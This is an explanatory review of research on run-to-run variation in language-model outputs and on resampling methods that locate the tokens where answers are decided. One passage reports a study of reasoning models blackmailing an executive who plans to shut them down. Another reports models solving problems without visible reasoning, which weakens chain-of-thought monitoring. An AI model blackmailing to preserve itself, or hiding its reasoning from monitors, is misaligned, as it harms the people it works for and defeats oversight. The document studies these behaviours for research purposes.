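The accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model, varied most on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for school students. Yuan and colleagues report standard deviations across bfloat16 set-ups of up to 9% in accuracy and 9,000 tokens in response length, and the full ranges are wider. In six set-ups with one type of GPU, the model solved between 11 and 16 of the 30 problems.

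The table gives this model's results in three number formats. The middle columns are for MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and the last two are for AIME.

| Format | Spacing between 16 and 32 | MATH500: problems with differing texts | MATH500: average position of first difference | AIME: standard deviation of accuracy | AIME: standard deviation of length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 0.125 | 99.6% | token 65 | 9.15 points | 9,190 tokens |
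| float16 | 0.016 | 86.0% | token 395 | 5.74 points | 5,990 tokens |
| float32 | 0.000002 | 5.8% | token 1,826 | 0 | 0 |

The accuracy figure for AIME is large partly because the test is so small that one changed answer moves accuracy by 3.3 points. On MATH500, the standard deviation in bfloat16 was only 1.0 point, although nearly every problem produced different texts. The two models without reasoning training varied by less than 2 points on AIME, but their responses were much shorter and so had fewer chances to diverge. Reasoning models may also have more near ties. Du and colleagues found very small margins 1.7 times as often in reasoning models as in ordinary models of the same size.

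Float32 takes about twice the memory and time of bfloat16. Yuan and colleagues therefore built LayerCast, which stores the weights in bfloat16 and converts them to float32 just before each calculation. It was almost as reproducible as full float32 and used 34% less memory. Neither method guarantees identical texts. Even in float32, the reasoning model's texts differed between set-ups on 24% of the hardest programming problems.

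Du and colleagues tried a repair that needs less computation, recomputing the token scores in float32 only when the margin was below 0.001, which happened at about 1% of positions. The share of GSM8K problems on which TinyLlama produced the same text in both 16-bit formats rose from 41% to 63%, and speed fell by less than 4%. Recomputing the scores at every position raised the share slightly less, to 60%, because it also created new differences where the texts would otherwise have agreed. The repair stopped helping at batch sizes of eight or more.

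### Perturbations at the limit of precision

Higher precision makes rounding errors smaller, but the network still responds erratically to changes of about their size. In *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, Islam and colleagues slightly changed a prompt's embeddings and recorded the final hidden state at the end of the prompt. Their directional condition number is the factor by which the network stretches a small change in one direction:

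κ(x, v) = ‖f(x + εv) − f(x)‖ / ε, as ε becomes very small

Here x is the input embedding, v is a direction of length 1, ε is the size of the change, and f is the network up to its final hidden state. In exact arithmetic, the ratio would normally settle at a fixed value as ε shrinks. On a computer, it passes through three regimes:

- In the constant regime, rounding removes the change completely. The output stays identical to the last digit, and the ratio is zero. For the prompt "The capital of France is" in float32, this happened when ε was below roughly 10⁻¹⁰.
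- In the chaotic regime, the change survives but rounding errors dominate the response. The ratio can exceed a million and hardly depends on the direction.
- In the signal-dominated regime, for example at ε = 0.1, the network responds mainly to the change itself. Some directions have much larger effects than others, as the network's derivatives predict.

Switching to bfloat16 or float64 moved the boundaries between the regimes but did not remove them.

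A ratio of a million can describe a tiny effect. For example, the ratio is a million if a change of 10⁻¹⁰ in the input moves the output by 0.0001. Islam and colleagues also increased ε in very small steps and calculated the ratio for each step. Most steps had no effect, so the median was zero, but a few caused sudden jumps that pushed the mean into the hundreds of thousands or millions.

They compared harmful requests from AdvBench with factual questions from TruthfulQA, partly to see whether safety training makes a model numerically less stable.

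| Model | Prompts | Mean instability | Median instability | Average logit margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | AdvBench | 676,000 | 0 | 0.62 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | TruthfulQA | 263,000 | 0 | 0.98 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AdvBench | 3,780,000 | 0 | 0.62 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | TruthfulQA | 8,840,000 | 0 | 0.54 |

Mean instability on harmful requests was 2.6 times as high as on factual questions in GPT-OSS-20B, but less than half as high in Llama-3.1-8B. The GPT-OSS figures come from only ten prompts per collection, run on a CPU, whereas the Llama figures come from 100 per collection, run on GPUs. A mean that depends on rare jumps is unreliable with only ten prompts. The perturbations also left the margins almost unchanged, and the measurements stop before the model generates a response, so these results provide no evidence that rounding makes a model more likely to comply with harmful requests.

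*Hidden Reliability Risks in Large Language Models* (2026) reports requests that a model refuses in one number format and answers in another. But its method searches for them, so the result does not indicate how common such cases are among ordinary requests.

The sudden jumps also seem to conflict with Khatri's finding that errors hardly grow from layer to layer, probably because the two experiments started with differences of different sizes. Islam and colleagues began with changes far smaller than the network's own rounding errors, and a change that survives can quickly grow to that size. The runs that Khatri compared already differed by ordinary rounding errors in the early layers.

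### Reproducible inference and what it hides

Engineers can make rounding errors identical in every run instead of making them smaller. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention, the operations that contain long sums, so that the order of addition for one request never depends on the other requests in the batch. With this batch-invariant method, all 1,000 responses about Feynman were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, a partly optimised version took 42 seconds, compared with 26 seconds without the method. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how developers added the method to SGLang, a widely used program for serving models.

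Gond and colleagues found that an early method for making answers reproducible, used in SGLang, cut the server's total output by 56% when just one of 11 simultaneous requests needed a reproducible answer. Their alternative lets the server generate tokens at full speed, recomputes them in groups of fixed size, and goes back whenever a recomputed token differs from the original. More than half of the requests needed no correction.

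*Detent* (Xin, Feng et al., 2026) keeps the fast GPU programs but fixes the settings that the software would otherwise adjust to the batch. This took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as normal serving, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for existing reproducible modes. Without such measures, a change in server load alone altered SGLang's answers to 33 of the 1,319 GSM8K problems. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) uses batch-invariant computation in both training and serving, and reports negligible overhead when generating text.

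Reproducibility is therefore now largely an engineering problem, but achieving it does not make a model less sensitive. With batch-invariant software, the near tie after Feynman's date of birth remains but is resolved the same way every time. A different GPU or a slightly reworded prompt could still reverse the result. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) applies this argument to safety tests, where a model's single greedy response may be harmless even though some of its sampled responses would not be.

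Yuan and colleagues' AIME results show that a reproducible score can differ from a model's average accuracy over many responses. With greedy decoding in float32, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B solved 13 of the 30 problems (43.3%) in all six set-ups on one type of GPU. When the researchers sampled 64 responses per problem at a temperature of 0.7, average accuracy was between 53% and 56% in every set-up and all three number formats. Part of the gap may come from the decoding rule, since greedy decoding and sampling need not be equally accurate. Rounding hardly changed the sampled average, but in bfloat16 it changed the greedy score by as many as five problems. The greedy score depends on a single path per problem, so repeated sampling is needed to estimate how likely the other paths were.

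## Sampling again from each position to find where the answer is decided

Bigelow and colleagues introduced Forking Paths Analysis in December 2024 to estimate how likely a model was to take another path. The method samples many continuations from each position in a response.

### An outcome distribution for every position

The analysis starts from a single response, the base path, which researchers usually generate by greedy decoding. It then has five steps:

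1. At each position of the base path, record the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. Bigelow and colleagues kept up to ten tokens, each with a probability of at least 5%.
2. Add each of these tokens to the text before that position and sample a batch of rollouts. They sampled 30 per token.
3. Extract the final answer from every rollout. They used a second, cheaper model for this.
4. Calculate the share of rollouts that end in each answer, first for each candidate token and then for the whole position, weighting the tokens by their probabilities.
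5. Look along the base path for forking points, where this outcome distribution changes abruptly.

Suppose two tokens are possible at some position, with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. Rollouts that begin with the likelier token end in answer A 90% of the time and otherwise in B. Rollouts that begin with the other token end in A only 20% of the time. The overall share of A at this position is

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69

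and the total variation distance between the two branches is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. The overall share alone would hide this gap. If both tokens led to A 69% of the time, the position would have the same outcome distribution, but the choice of token would make no difference.

The share of A rises by 21 points at the next position if the base path takes the likelier token, and falls by 49 points if it takes the other. Weighted by their probabilities, the two changes cancel (0.7 × 21 = 0.3 × 49). This is always true, because the distribution at one position is the average of the possible distributions one token later. A sampled path therefore has no systematic drift towards any answer, but a greedy path can drift because it always takes the likelier token.

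Bigelow and colleagues also weighted each rollout by its probability. Likely rollouts already turn up more often in a sample, so this weighting counts their probability twice, and a few very likely rollouts can dominate the result. The example above avoids this problem by using unweighted shares.

### Detecting the jumps

To find abrupt changes, Bigelow and colleagues reduced each outcome distribution to one number, its distance from the distribution at the start of the response. They then used a model that divides the curve of these distances into segments, fits a straight line to each, and estimates the number and positions of the breaks. They counted a response as having a change point if at least one break was more than nine times as probable as none under the model.

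Reducing a distribution to one number can hide some changes. If answers B and C are equally likely at the start, a distribution with all its probability on B is as far from the starting distribution as one with all its probability on C, so the curve stays flat when the answer switches from one to the other.

A change point also appears only if the base path itself takes the decisive token. To count the decisive tokens that the base path passed by, Bigelow and colleagues borrowed survival analysis, which statisticians use to study how long patients or machines last. The hazard h(t) is the total probability, at position t, of tokens whose outcome distribution lies far from that of the token on the base path. The standard formula for the chance of getting through the first t positions without sampling such a token is

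S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

The formula printed in the paper is instead one minus the product of the hazards, which cannot be right. With a hazard of 0.1 at every position, the standard formula gives survival probabilities of 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73 for the first three positions, while the printed one gives 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999, so survival would rise from one position to the next. The paper's survival curves fall, as they should, so the mistake is probably only in the printed equation.

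### What the method found in GPT-3.5

Bigelow and colleagues applied the analysis to GPT-3.5, now several generations old, on about 30 questions from each of seven tasks. The last column below shows the average chance of reaching the end of the response without sampling a decisive alternative. With only two possible answers, "decisive" means a total variation distance of more than about 0.42.

| Task | Responses with a change point | Average survival to the end |
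|---|---|---|
| CoinFlip (tracking a coin) | 0% | 20% |
| LastLetter (joining the last letters of names) | 63% | 30% |
| AQuA (multiple-choice mathematics) | 30% | 33% |
| GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) | 27% | 18% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 43% | 13% |
| HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) | 32% | 26% |
| StoryCloze (writing a story with one of two endings) | 7% | 27% |

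The two measures can give very different impressions. No CoinFlip response had a change point, yet average survival was only 20%. A hazard of 1.6% at each position is enough to lower survival to 20% over 100 positions. This doesn't mean that 80% of new responses would end in a different answer, because a decisive token only shifts the probabilities of the answers.

In one HotpotQA response, the correct answer, the actress Robin Tunney, was the most common outcome until token 34. At that token the model wrote "Mia", beginning a false statement that Mia Sara was born on 19 June 1972, and the distribution of final answers then concentrated on Mia Sara. Choosing "Robin" there instead led to completely different outcomes. Other forks were harder to anticipate. In a GSM8K response about electricity use, the most common final answer was $3,528 if the model opened a parenthesis after "weekly consumption"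 and $504 if it did not. Both were wrong, although the correct answer, 21, had been the most common at the start.

### How much of the variation is sampling noise

Thirty rollouts give only a rough estimate of an outcome distribution. If the true share of an answer is p, its standard error with S rollouts is

√(p(1 − p) / S)

For p = 0.5, the standard error is 9 percentage points with 30 rollouts, 3.5 with 200 and 1.6 with 1,000. If the true share of A is 50% throughout a 200-token response, no token affects the answer. With 30 rollouts per position, about 9% of pairs of neighbouring positions would still appear to differ by more than 20 points, producing nearly 20 false jumps. With 200 rollouts, the chance of such a jump would be about one in 20,000 for a given pair.

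Sampling each candidate token separately reduces the standard error somewhat. In the earlier example with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, running 30 rollouts from each token gives a standard error of 4.4 percentage points for the overall share of A. If the 60 rollouts drew their first token at random, the error would be 6.0 points.

In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) measured this noise on 100 multiple-choice questions from MMLU. An autonomous AI agent called Silico carried out the research and drafted the paper under human direction. It generated 1.77 billion tokens with two 8-billion-parameter models. It started rollouts at every token for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and at every sentence for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model that writes much longer responses. It sampled 200 rollouts for each likely next token, and 1,000 for two of the questions.

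With hundreds of rollouts, the jagged curves became smooth except at a few forking points. Much of the apparent sensitivity at ordinary tokens in small samples is therefore sampling noise. Genuine forks differ from this noise because they remain as the number of rollouts increases. The error shrank in proportion to 1/√S, as the formula predicts, so halving it takes four times as many rollouts. This law gives a slope of −0.5 on logarithmic axes, and the measured slope was −0.49 for the two questions with 1,000 rollouts and between −0.46 and −0.48 across the full set.

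Because the true curve is smooth between forks, neighbouring positions carry almost the same information. *Forking Fast* uses this to reduce the number of rollouts needed. It first divides the response into segments with a change-point algorithm, then averages each position with its neighbours in the same segment. With 30 rollouts at every token, the smoothed estimate was as accurate as an unsmoothed estimate from about 7.3 times as many rollouts. With rollouts at only every fourth token, the gain was 3.3-fold, and it disappeared with 100 rollouts at that spacing. The paper estimates the overall gain at about fifteenfold between forks and fourfold if the analysis must also locate the forks accurately.

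Smoothing helps less at larger forks. It improved accuracy around forks where the distribution shifted by more than 0.10 in total variation distance between neighbouring positions, but gave no advantage above 0.15. Above 0.20, a size found in only 21 questions, the smoothed estimates were slightly worse than the raw ones. Skipping positions also makes estimates near forks less accurate. With 30 rollouts, the error within ten tokens of a fork rose from 0.07 when sampling every four tokens to 0.16 when sampling every sixteen, a spacing that effectively missed the fork.

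Average accuracy hides such failures because most positions are not near a fork. A version of the method that averaged neighbours without looking for breaks kept more than 90% of the average improvement, but it blurred the forks. In one response by the reasoning model, this version had an error of 0.27, compared with 0.009 for the full method. The fork in that response came where the rollouts stopped reaching any answer. Rollouts for this model were limited to 1,536 tokens, so a sentence that begins a long detour could produce such a fork even if the model would eventually have reached the same answer.

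### Sampling from whole sentences

Sampling from every token is impractical for reasoning models, which often write thousands of tokens per problem. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) therefore started rollouts from each sentence. They studied the reasoning model R1-Distill-Qwen-14B on ten mathematics problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem, they took one correct and one incorrect response, averaging 144 sentences, and sampled 100 rollouts per sentence.

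Their counterfactual importance compares what happens when the model keeps a sentence S_i with what happens when it writes a new sentence T_i in its place. The new sentence often means the same as the old one, and such rollouts reveal little about what would happen without it. Bogdan and colleagues therefore kept only the rollouts in which a separate model judged T_i to differ in meaning. The importance of a sentence is then a KL divergence between two outcome distributions:

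importance(S_i) = KL(answers when T_i differs from S_i ‖ answers when S_i stays)

Suppose 80% of rollouts are right when a sentence is kept. The model then rewrites the sentence 100 times, with one rollout from each new version. Sixty versions keep the original meaning, and 80% of their rollouts are right. The other 40 change the meaning, and only 30% of their rollouts are right. The sentence's importance is 0.10 when calculated from all 100 rollouts, 60% of which are right, but 0.58 when calculated from only the 40 where the meaning changed.

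Sentences that set out a plan and sentences that express doubt or backtrack, such as those beginning with "Wait", had the highest average importance. Calculations, which made up a third of all sentences, and recalled facts had less influence. The pattern was similar in a second reasoning model, with 8 billion parameters.

A simpler method, which interrupts the model after each sentence and forces it to answer at once, gives a different ranking, in which calculations cause the largest changes. A forced answer can improve when a needed result appears in the text, even if an earlier plan had already made that result almost certain to follow. Forced answers can therefore make a decision appear to happen later than it did. For the same reason, the long stretches without change that *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* found by tracking forced answers may contain sentences that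 determined what the model would work out next.

In one response, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first reasoned that five base-16 digits with four binary digits each make 20. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three digits. While the model pursued the answer 20, the share of rollouts that ended correctly fell from sentence 6 to sentence 12. It rose sharply at sentence 13, where the model decided to convert the number to decimal first. Forcing an answer at that point did not reveal the rise, because the model had not yet done the conversion.

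Bogdan and colleagues chose the ten problems because the outcome varied, so they are not typical. Easier or harder problems would probably contain fewer influential sentences. The measure is also unreliable when resampling a sentence keeps producing one with the same meaning, because fewer than ten of the 100 rollouts may remain for the comparison.

### Ideas that come back after removal

Replacing a sentence may not remove its idea, because the model may express it again later. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, call an idea resilient if it keeps returning. To measure resilience, they resample from the start of the sentence and search the new text for the closest match in meaning. If the match is close enough, they resample from there and search again. The score is the number of rounds the idea survives. They then calculate a stricter form of importance, using only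 rollouts in which the idea never returns.

Macar and colleagues applied this to a fictional scenario in which an AI agent learns from company emails that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. They analysed 20 responses that ended in blackmail from each of four reasoning models. The ordinary measure of importance was roughly equal for all types of sentence. With the stricter measure, sentences that formed a plan stood out, while statements such as "My primary goal is survival" had almost no effect, with a KL divergence of 0.001 to 0.003. These statements also disappeared after about one to four rounds. The statements therefore seem to have contributed little to the decision, although Macar and colleagues caution that a model's written reasoning need not match its internal computation.

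*Thought Branches* also compared two ways of inserting a sentence that might discourage blackmail, for example by expressing doubt. Sentences written by hand or copied from another context had almost no effect. Sentences with the intended meaning that the model itself generated at that position had much larger effects, and some types reduced blackmail by up to 100%. Inserting handwritten or copied sentences can therefore make a response look more stable than it is. This pattern did not hold in mathematics problems, where handwritten sentences had no visible effect on the next few words in 9% of cases, compared with 32% for the model's own sentences.

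Some influences have no forking point. Macar and colleagues gave a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured option B. They selected 40 responses that gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They copied longer and longer openings of each response into a prompt without the hint and sampled 100 rollouts from each opening. The share of rollouts that gave the hinted answer usually grew gradually, with no jump at any one sentence. Hints also made the model write "Wait" 30% less often. Many slightly biased sentences can together decide an answer even if each has low importance.

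### Looking for forks without rollouts

A shortcut that requires no rollouts is to look for positions where the next token is uncertain, usually measured by entropy. Entropy is high when many tokens share the probability and zero when one token is certain. Uncertainty about the next token need not mean uncertainty about the answer, so it can be confusing that some researchers also call high-entropy tokens "forking tokens".

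According to *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?* (2026), earlier work found that roughly 20% of tokens in a chain of thought have high entropy, and that most of these are connectives such as "wait" and "thus". The paper constructs an example in which entropy ranks two positions in the wrong order. At the first position, the model's probability is spread across connectives, but the content that follows is nearly certain, with an entropy of only 0.08 nats. The second position has lower overall entropy, but its content entropy is 1.34 nats.

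*Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) gives an example from a response by OLMo-3.1-32B-Think, a 32-billion-parameter model. In the first quarter of the response, the estimated chance of a correct answer varied between 62% and 100% while the model repeatedly made and repaired mistakes in an area calculation. Six of the ten positions selected by entropy came much later, when every rollout was correct. Each estimate used only 16 rollouts, so its standard error near 80% is about 10 points, and some of the early variation may be noise. Even so, the stable results later in the response are enough to show that entropy selected the wrong positions.

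The tokens selected depend on the selection rule. *Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026) chose positions using the model's confidence, and on the AIME 2024 competition problems 83% of them fell within a key reasoning step or right after one. The most common tokens at these positions were digits, variables and operators. These positions are therefore plausible forking points, but only rollouts can show whether a different symbol would have changed the answer or just led to an equivalent equation.

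Another approach is to hide a sentence from the model and measure how this affects the rest of the text. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) develops such a method and criticises resampling for requiring a lot of computation. Bogdan and colleagues had earlier tried a version of this by blocking attention to one sentence at a time. Their results correlated only weakly with those from resampling, at 0.20 on average and 0.34 for sentences close together. Blocking attention isolates the direct effect of one sentence on another, whereas resampling also includes effects that pass through the sentences in between, so the two were unlikely to match perfectly.

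Macar and colleagues reduced the computation in a different way when they studied how a model screens job applicants. They generated 500 responses for each version of a résumé and sampled just one rollout from each sentence. They then grouped sentences with similar meanings and averaged their effects. For one résumé, sentences like "But the question is whether he should be interviewed" raised the chance of an interview by 7.5 points. "Therefore, the answer is no" came before a rejection 99% of the time but had almost no effect of its own, because the earlier text had already determined the decision. This design can identify which kinds of sentence matter across many responses, but not where the answer is decided in a particular response.

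### The cost of resampling and the need for visible reasoning

Resampling is expensive because the number of starting positions and the length of the rollouts both grow with the length of the response. If a response has T tokens, a rollout from position t continues for about T − t more. With S rollouts at every position, the total is

S × ((T − 1) + (T − 2) + … + 1) ≈ S × T² / 2

Doubling the length of the response therefore quadruples the number of tokens generated. With 30 rollouts per position, a response of 250 tokens requires about 940,000 tokens, close to the one million per response that Bigelow and colleagues reported for GPT-3.5. The responses in *Thought Anchors* averaged 4,208 tokens, and the same analysis of a response of that length would require about 266 million. Starting 100 rollouts from each of 144 sentences reduces this to about 30 million, which is still far too many for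 monitoring a model while people use it.

The method also requires prefills, which Anthropic's newer models reject, and the token-level version needs the probabilities of the candidate tokens too.

Even full access is of limited use if a model does the decisive work without writing it down. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models before release, warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. One of the institute's tests measured how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without written steps. The Chinese technology outlet 凤凰网科技 reports in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI found in *What affects chain-of-thought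 monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) that this ability improves as base models get better at predicting text, so it will probably keep growing.

These tests measure what models can do without written reasoning. They do not show that written reasoning has no effect on the answer when a model produces it. But if the network computes its answer before it generates the first token, sampling again from any position will give nearly the same distribution of answers, and the analysis will find no forking point. The same would happen if the model had memorised the answer, so rollouts alone could not distinguish hidden reasoning from recall.

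## Tokens at which the chance of a correct answer jumps or collapses

When a question has a known correct answer, researchers can reduce the outcome distribution at a position to a single success probability, the chance that a rollout from there ends in the correct answer. If 48 of 64 rollouts do, the estimate is 0.75. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Cliff Tokens*, use this probability to find single tokens at which a response starts to go wrong. Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, call it the potential and use it to study how a response reaches a correct answer.

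Success probability does not show a switch from one wrong answer to another, but its changes follow two simple rules that limit how many decisive tokens a response can contain and which tokens can be decisive.

### How much the success probability can change

Let V_t be the success probability after t tokens, and let p be its value before the first token. After the last token, T, the answer is either right or wrong, so V_T is 1 or 0. As with the outcome distribution, the value at every earlier position is the average over the possible next tokens v, weighted by their probabilities q(v):

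V_t = Σ_v q(v) V_{t+1}(v)

Mathematicians call a process with this property a martingale. The expected change at each step is zero, whatever happened before. If D_t is the change at step t, the product of the changes at two different steps therefore averages zero as well. Squaring the total change from start to finish then leaves only the squares of the individual changes:

E[D_1² + D_2² + … + D_T²] = E[(V_T − p)²] = p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

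The third expression holds because the total change is 1 − p with probability p and −p with probability 1 − p. This is standard probability theory and applies to any language model, as long as the response and the rollouts use the same sampling settings. It does not apply to greedy responses.

At p = 0.5, the squared changes add up to 0.25 on average, though a single response can exceed this. One jump of 0.35 contributes about 0.12, or half of the average total. If 1,000 tokens shared that total equally, each would change the success probability by only 0.016. Either pattern is consistent with the rule, but large changes must be rare. The expected number of changes of size d or more cannot exceed p(1 − p)/d². At p = 0.5, this limit is about two per response for changes of at least 0.35, and 25 for changes of at least 0.1.

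Adding up the measured squared changes would test the rule poorly, because the sampling noise would be much larger than the true changes. With 64 rollouts per position and a success probability near 0.5, noise alone adds about 0.0078 to each squared difference between neighbouring estimates. Over 1,000 tokens, that adds up to 7.8, about 30 times the true total.

The second rule concerns a single token. Suppose the model picks a token that had probability q, and let V_other be the average success probability after the alternatives. Then

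V_{t+1} − V_t = (1 − q)(V_{t+1} − V_other)

so the change can never be larger than 1 − q. A token with a probability of 99% can move the success probability by at most 0.01, since almost every rollout from the previous position already went through it.

### Pivotal tokens

Microsoft used success probability in training its model Phi-4, released in December 2024. The method, Pivotal Token Search, estimates the success probability at both ends of a response. If the two values differ by more than a set gap, it splits the response and repeats the comparison on each part until it has narrowed large changes down to single tokens. Each of these pivotal tokens supplies a training pair of one token that raises the success probability and one that lowers it.

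Many pivotal tokens were not mistakes. In one algebra problem, multiplying both sides by each denominator in turn was as valid as cross-multiplying, but the model was more likely to reach the right answer by cross-multiplying. Splitting the response into parts takes far fewer rollouts than testing every token, but it can miss changes in the chance of a correct answer that cancel out within the same part.

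Microsoft used only questions with a starting success probability between 0.2 and 0.8, because pivotal tokens were rare on very easy and very hard ones. They are rare there because, by the first rule, the squared changes add up on average to 0.25 when the starting probability is 0.5, but to less than 0.05 when it is 0.05 or 0.95.

### Erratic paths to a right answer

Bachmann and colleagues examined how the success probability develops over a whole response. They sampled 128 responses from each of six models to every problem in AIME 2024. They kept the correct responses to problems that the model did not always solve, cut each response into 20 chunks and estimated the success probability with 128 rollouts per chunk. They then counted four features:

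- A tangent is a fall of at least 30 percentage points, over any number of chunks.
- An insight is a rise of at least 40 points from one chunk to the next, except at the very end.
- A late guess is a response whose success probability was still below 5% just before the last step.
- A curve is monotone if it never falls by more than 10 points in one step.

The table shows the share of correct responses with each feature. Only the two Qwen3 models are reasoning models.

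| Model | Tangent | Insight | Late guess | Monotone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5% | 40% | 20% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.5% | 62% | 14% | 42% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33% | 46% | 6% | 15% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 40% | 37% | 5% | 17% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 41% | 55% | 10% | 15% |
| Qwen3-32B | 18% | 36% | 0% | 36% |

These responses are all correct, so their success probability has to rise overall. Bachmann and colleagues prove that its average over correct responses never falls from one token to the next. This is a selection effect, because tokens that improve the chances are more common among responses that succeed. In the previous section's example, the success probability was 0.69, and the next token raised it to 0.9 with probability 0.7 or lowered it to 0.2 with probability 0.3. Among responses that end correctly, the average after this token is 0.84. About 9% of them still take the worse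 token, so the success probability can fall within a single correct response even though the average doesn't.

The last column of the table is the least reliable. If the true success probability stayed at 50%, sampling noise alone would produce at least one apparent fall of more than 10 points in about two thirds of curves. Insights and tangents involve much larger changes, which noise would rarely produce.

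Bachmann and colleagues conclude that tangents are more common in reasoning models. This holds among the Qwen models, but both Llama models had more tangents than Qwen3-32B, so the model family may matter as much as reasoning training.

Some of the sharp changes are easy to interpret. In a geometry problem about boxes, Qwen2.5-7B first tried an inequality that gave too loose a bound, and its chance of success fell. That chance recovered when the model identified that two sides of the box must be equal, and rose again when it found a root of a cubic equation. The final rise came from simple arithmetic, although the model had just done harder arithmetic reliably.

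In another problem, a woman walks nine kilometres at different speeds and always spends the same time in a coffee shop. A small Qwen2.5 model set up the equations and solved them for her speed, but this barely raised its probability of success. The probability rose sharply when the model used the speed to work out the time in the shop, which most people would find easier. A rise marks a step at which the model's other rollouts often fail, so a step that the model always gets right leaves the curve flat, even if the solution depends on it.

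A model may also guess late, in which case the earlier reasoning contributed little to the answer. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a guess can be correct by chance. In one case, Qwen3-0.6B wrote a long derivation and then gave the correct answer, 80, although it wrote that the number did not follow from the derivation. Such guesses inflate pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

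Bachmann and colleagues also tested whether one model could use another's progress by having Qwen3-0.6B continue from partial reasoning by the much larger Qwen3-32B. The first 20% of the larger model's text was enough for a clear improvement. Text from GPT-OSS-20B, a model from a different developer, helped too. At least some of the rise in success probability therefore comes from useful content rather than from how a model responds to its own wording.

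### A statistical test for cliffs

A chunk can contain hundreds of tokens, so these curves do not show which token caused a fall. Ko and colleagues therefore ran 64 rollouts from every token. They sampled one response per problem from each of seven models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, using 100 problems from GSM1K, a newer counterpart of GSM8K, 100 from MATH500 and all 30 from AIME 2025. The 1,610 responses took 4,047 hours on A100 GPUs.

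They define a cliff token as one at which the success probability falls by more than sampling noise explains. If the estimates before and after a token are a and b, and N is the number of rollouts, the token counts as a cliff when

a − b > 0.1 + 1.645 × √(a(1 − a)/N + b(1 − b)/N)

The square root is the standard error of the difference. With the factor 1.645, a true fall of exactly 0.1 would pass the test about 5% of the time.

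In a response by Qwen3-4B to an AIME problem, the estimated success probability fell from 0.69 to 0.34 at one token. The standard error is √((0.69 × 0.31 + 0.34 × 0.66)/64), or 0.083, so the fall of 0.35 exceeds the threshold of 0.1 + 1.645 × 0.083 ≈ 0.24. A second cliff later took the estimate from 0.44 to 0.16. The model then wrote "But wait" and started to correct its arithmetic. The estimate rose to 0.80, and the final answer was correct. Neither cliff was at the arithmetic error, a miscalculated 443.

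In other responses, the chance of a correct answer collapses at the token where the model makes a mistake. For example, when Llama-3.1-8B had to factorise 1,092 (2 × 2 × 3 × 7 × 13), it wrote a 7 where the 3 should have been, and most rollouts from that token ended in a wrong answer.

Across all models, Ko and colleagues found 709 cliff tokens with a base threshold of 0.1, but only 202 with a threshold of 0.2 and 80 with 0.4. Most models had more cliffs in incorrect responses than in correct ones, partly because the probability of success has to fall to zero over an incorrect response but rise over a correct one.

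### Resampling without the cliff token

Ko and colleagues then sampled new rollouts from just before and just after the first cliff in each incorrect response. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM1K, 60% of rollouts were correct when they started before the cliff token and 23% when they started after it. This result is based on 21 responses, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference is 23 to 50 percentage points. Qwen3-4B had only four such responses on the same benchmark, and its rates were 38% and 36%.

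The share of correct rollouts from a position is the success probability there, so this experiment measures the same fall again with fresh samples. The second measurement is a useful check on the detection, because picking the largest falls from thousands of noisy estimates will exaggerate many of them.

A token counted as a cliff only if the estimated chance of a correct answer fell by at least 0.18 there. In fresh rollouts, the average fall across responses with a cliff was 0.26 for Llama-3.1-8B but only 0.08 for Qwen3-8B. This suggests that many of Qwen3-8B's cliffs were much smaller than they first appeared, or did not exist.

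Ko and colleagues also report that, for every response, at least one of 64 rollouts started before the cliff was correct. This is expected, because the success probability can fall by 0.18 only if it was at least 0.18 beforehand, and at 0.18 all 64 rollouts would fail about three times in a million.

Of the 358 responses that contained a cliff, 116 (32.4%) still ended correctly. Ko and colleagues take this as evidence that models can recover, and the "But wait" example is convincing. But some recovery follows from the definition, since a success probability of 0.34 after a cliff means that 34% of continuations will be correct. False cliffs also raise the share of correct responses. The average fall in fresh rollouts was 0.11 in the correct responses, about half the average in the incorrect ones. Qwen3-8B had the highest share of correct responses after a cliff, at 52%, but these showed almost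 no fall in fresh rollouts.

### Cliffs at near-certain tokens

Ko and colleagues divide cliffs into three types. A deterministic cliff is a token to which the model gave a probability above 99%. An uncertain cliff was also the model's top choice, but other tokens had substantial probability. A sampled-off cliff was not the top choice and was picked by chance during sampling. The last column of the table shows how common tokens with a probability above 99% are among all tokens in the responses.

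| Model | Deterministic cliffs | Uncertain cliffs | Sampled-off cliffs | Near-certain share of all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 47.9% | 34.4% | 17.7% | 69.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 44.4% | 36.1% | 19.4% | 73.9% |
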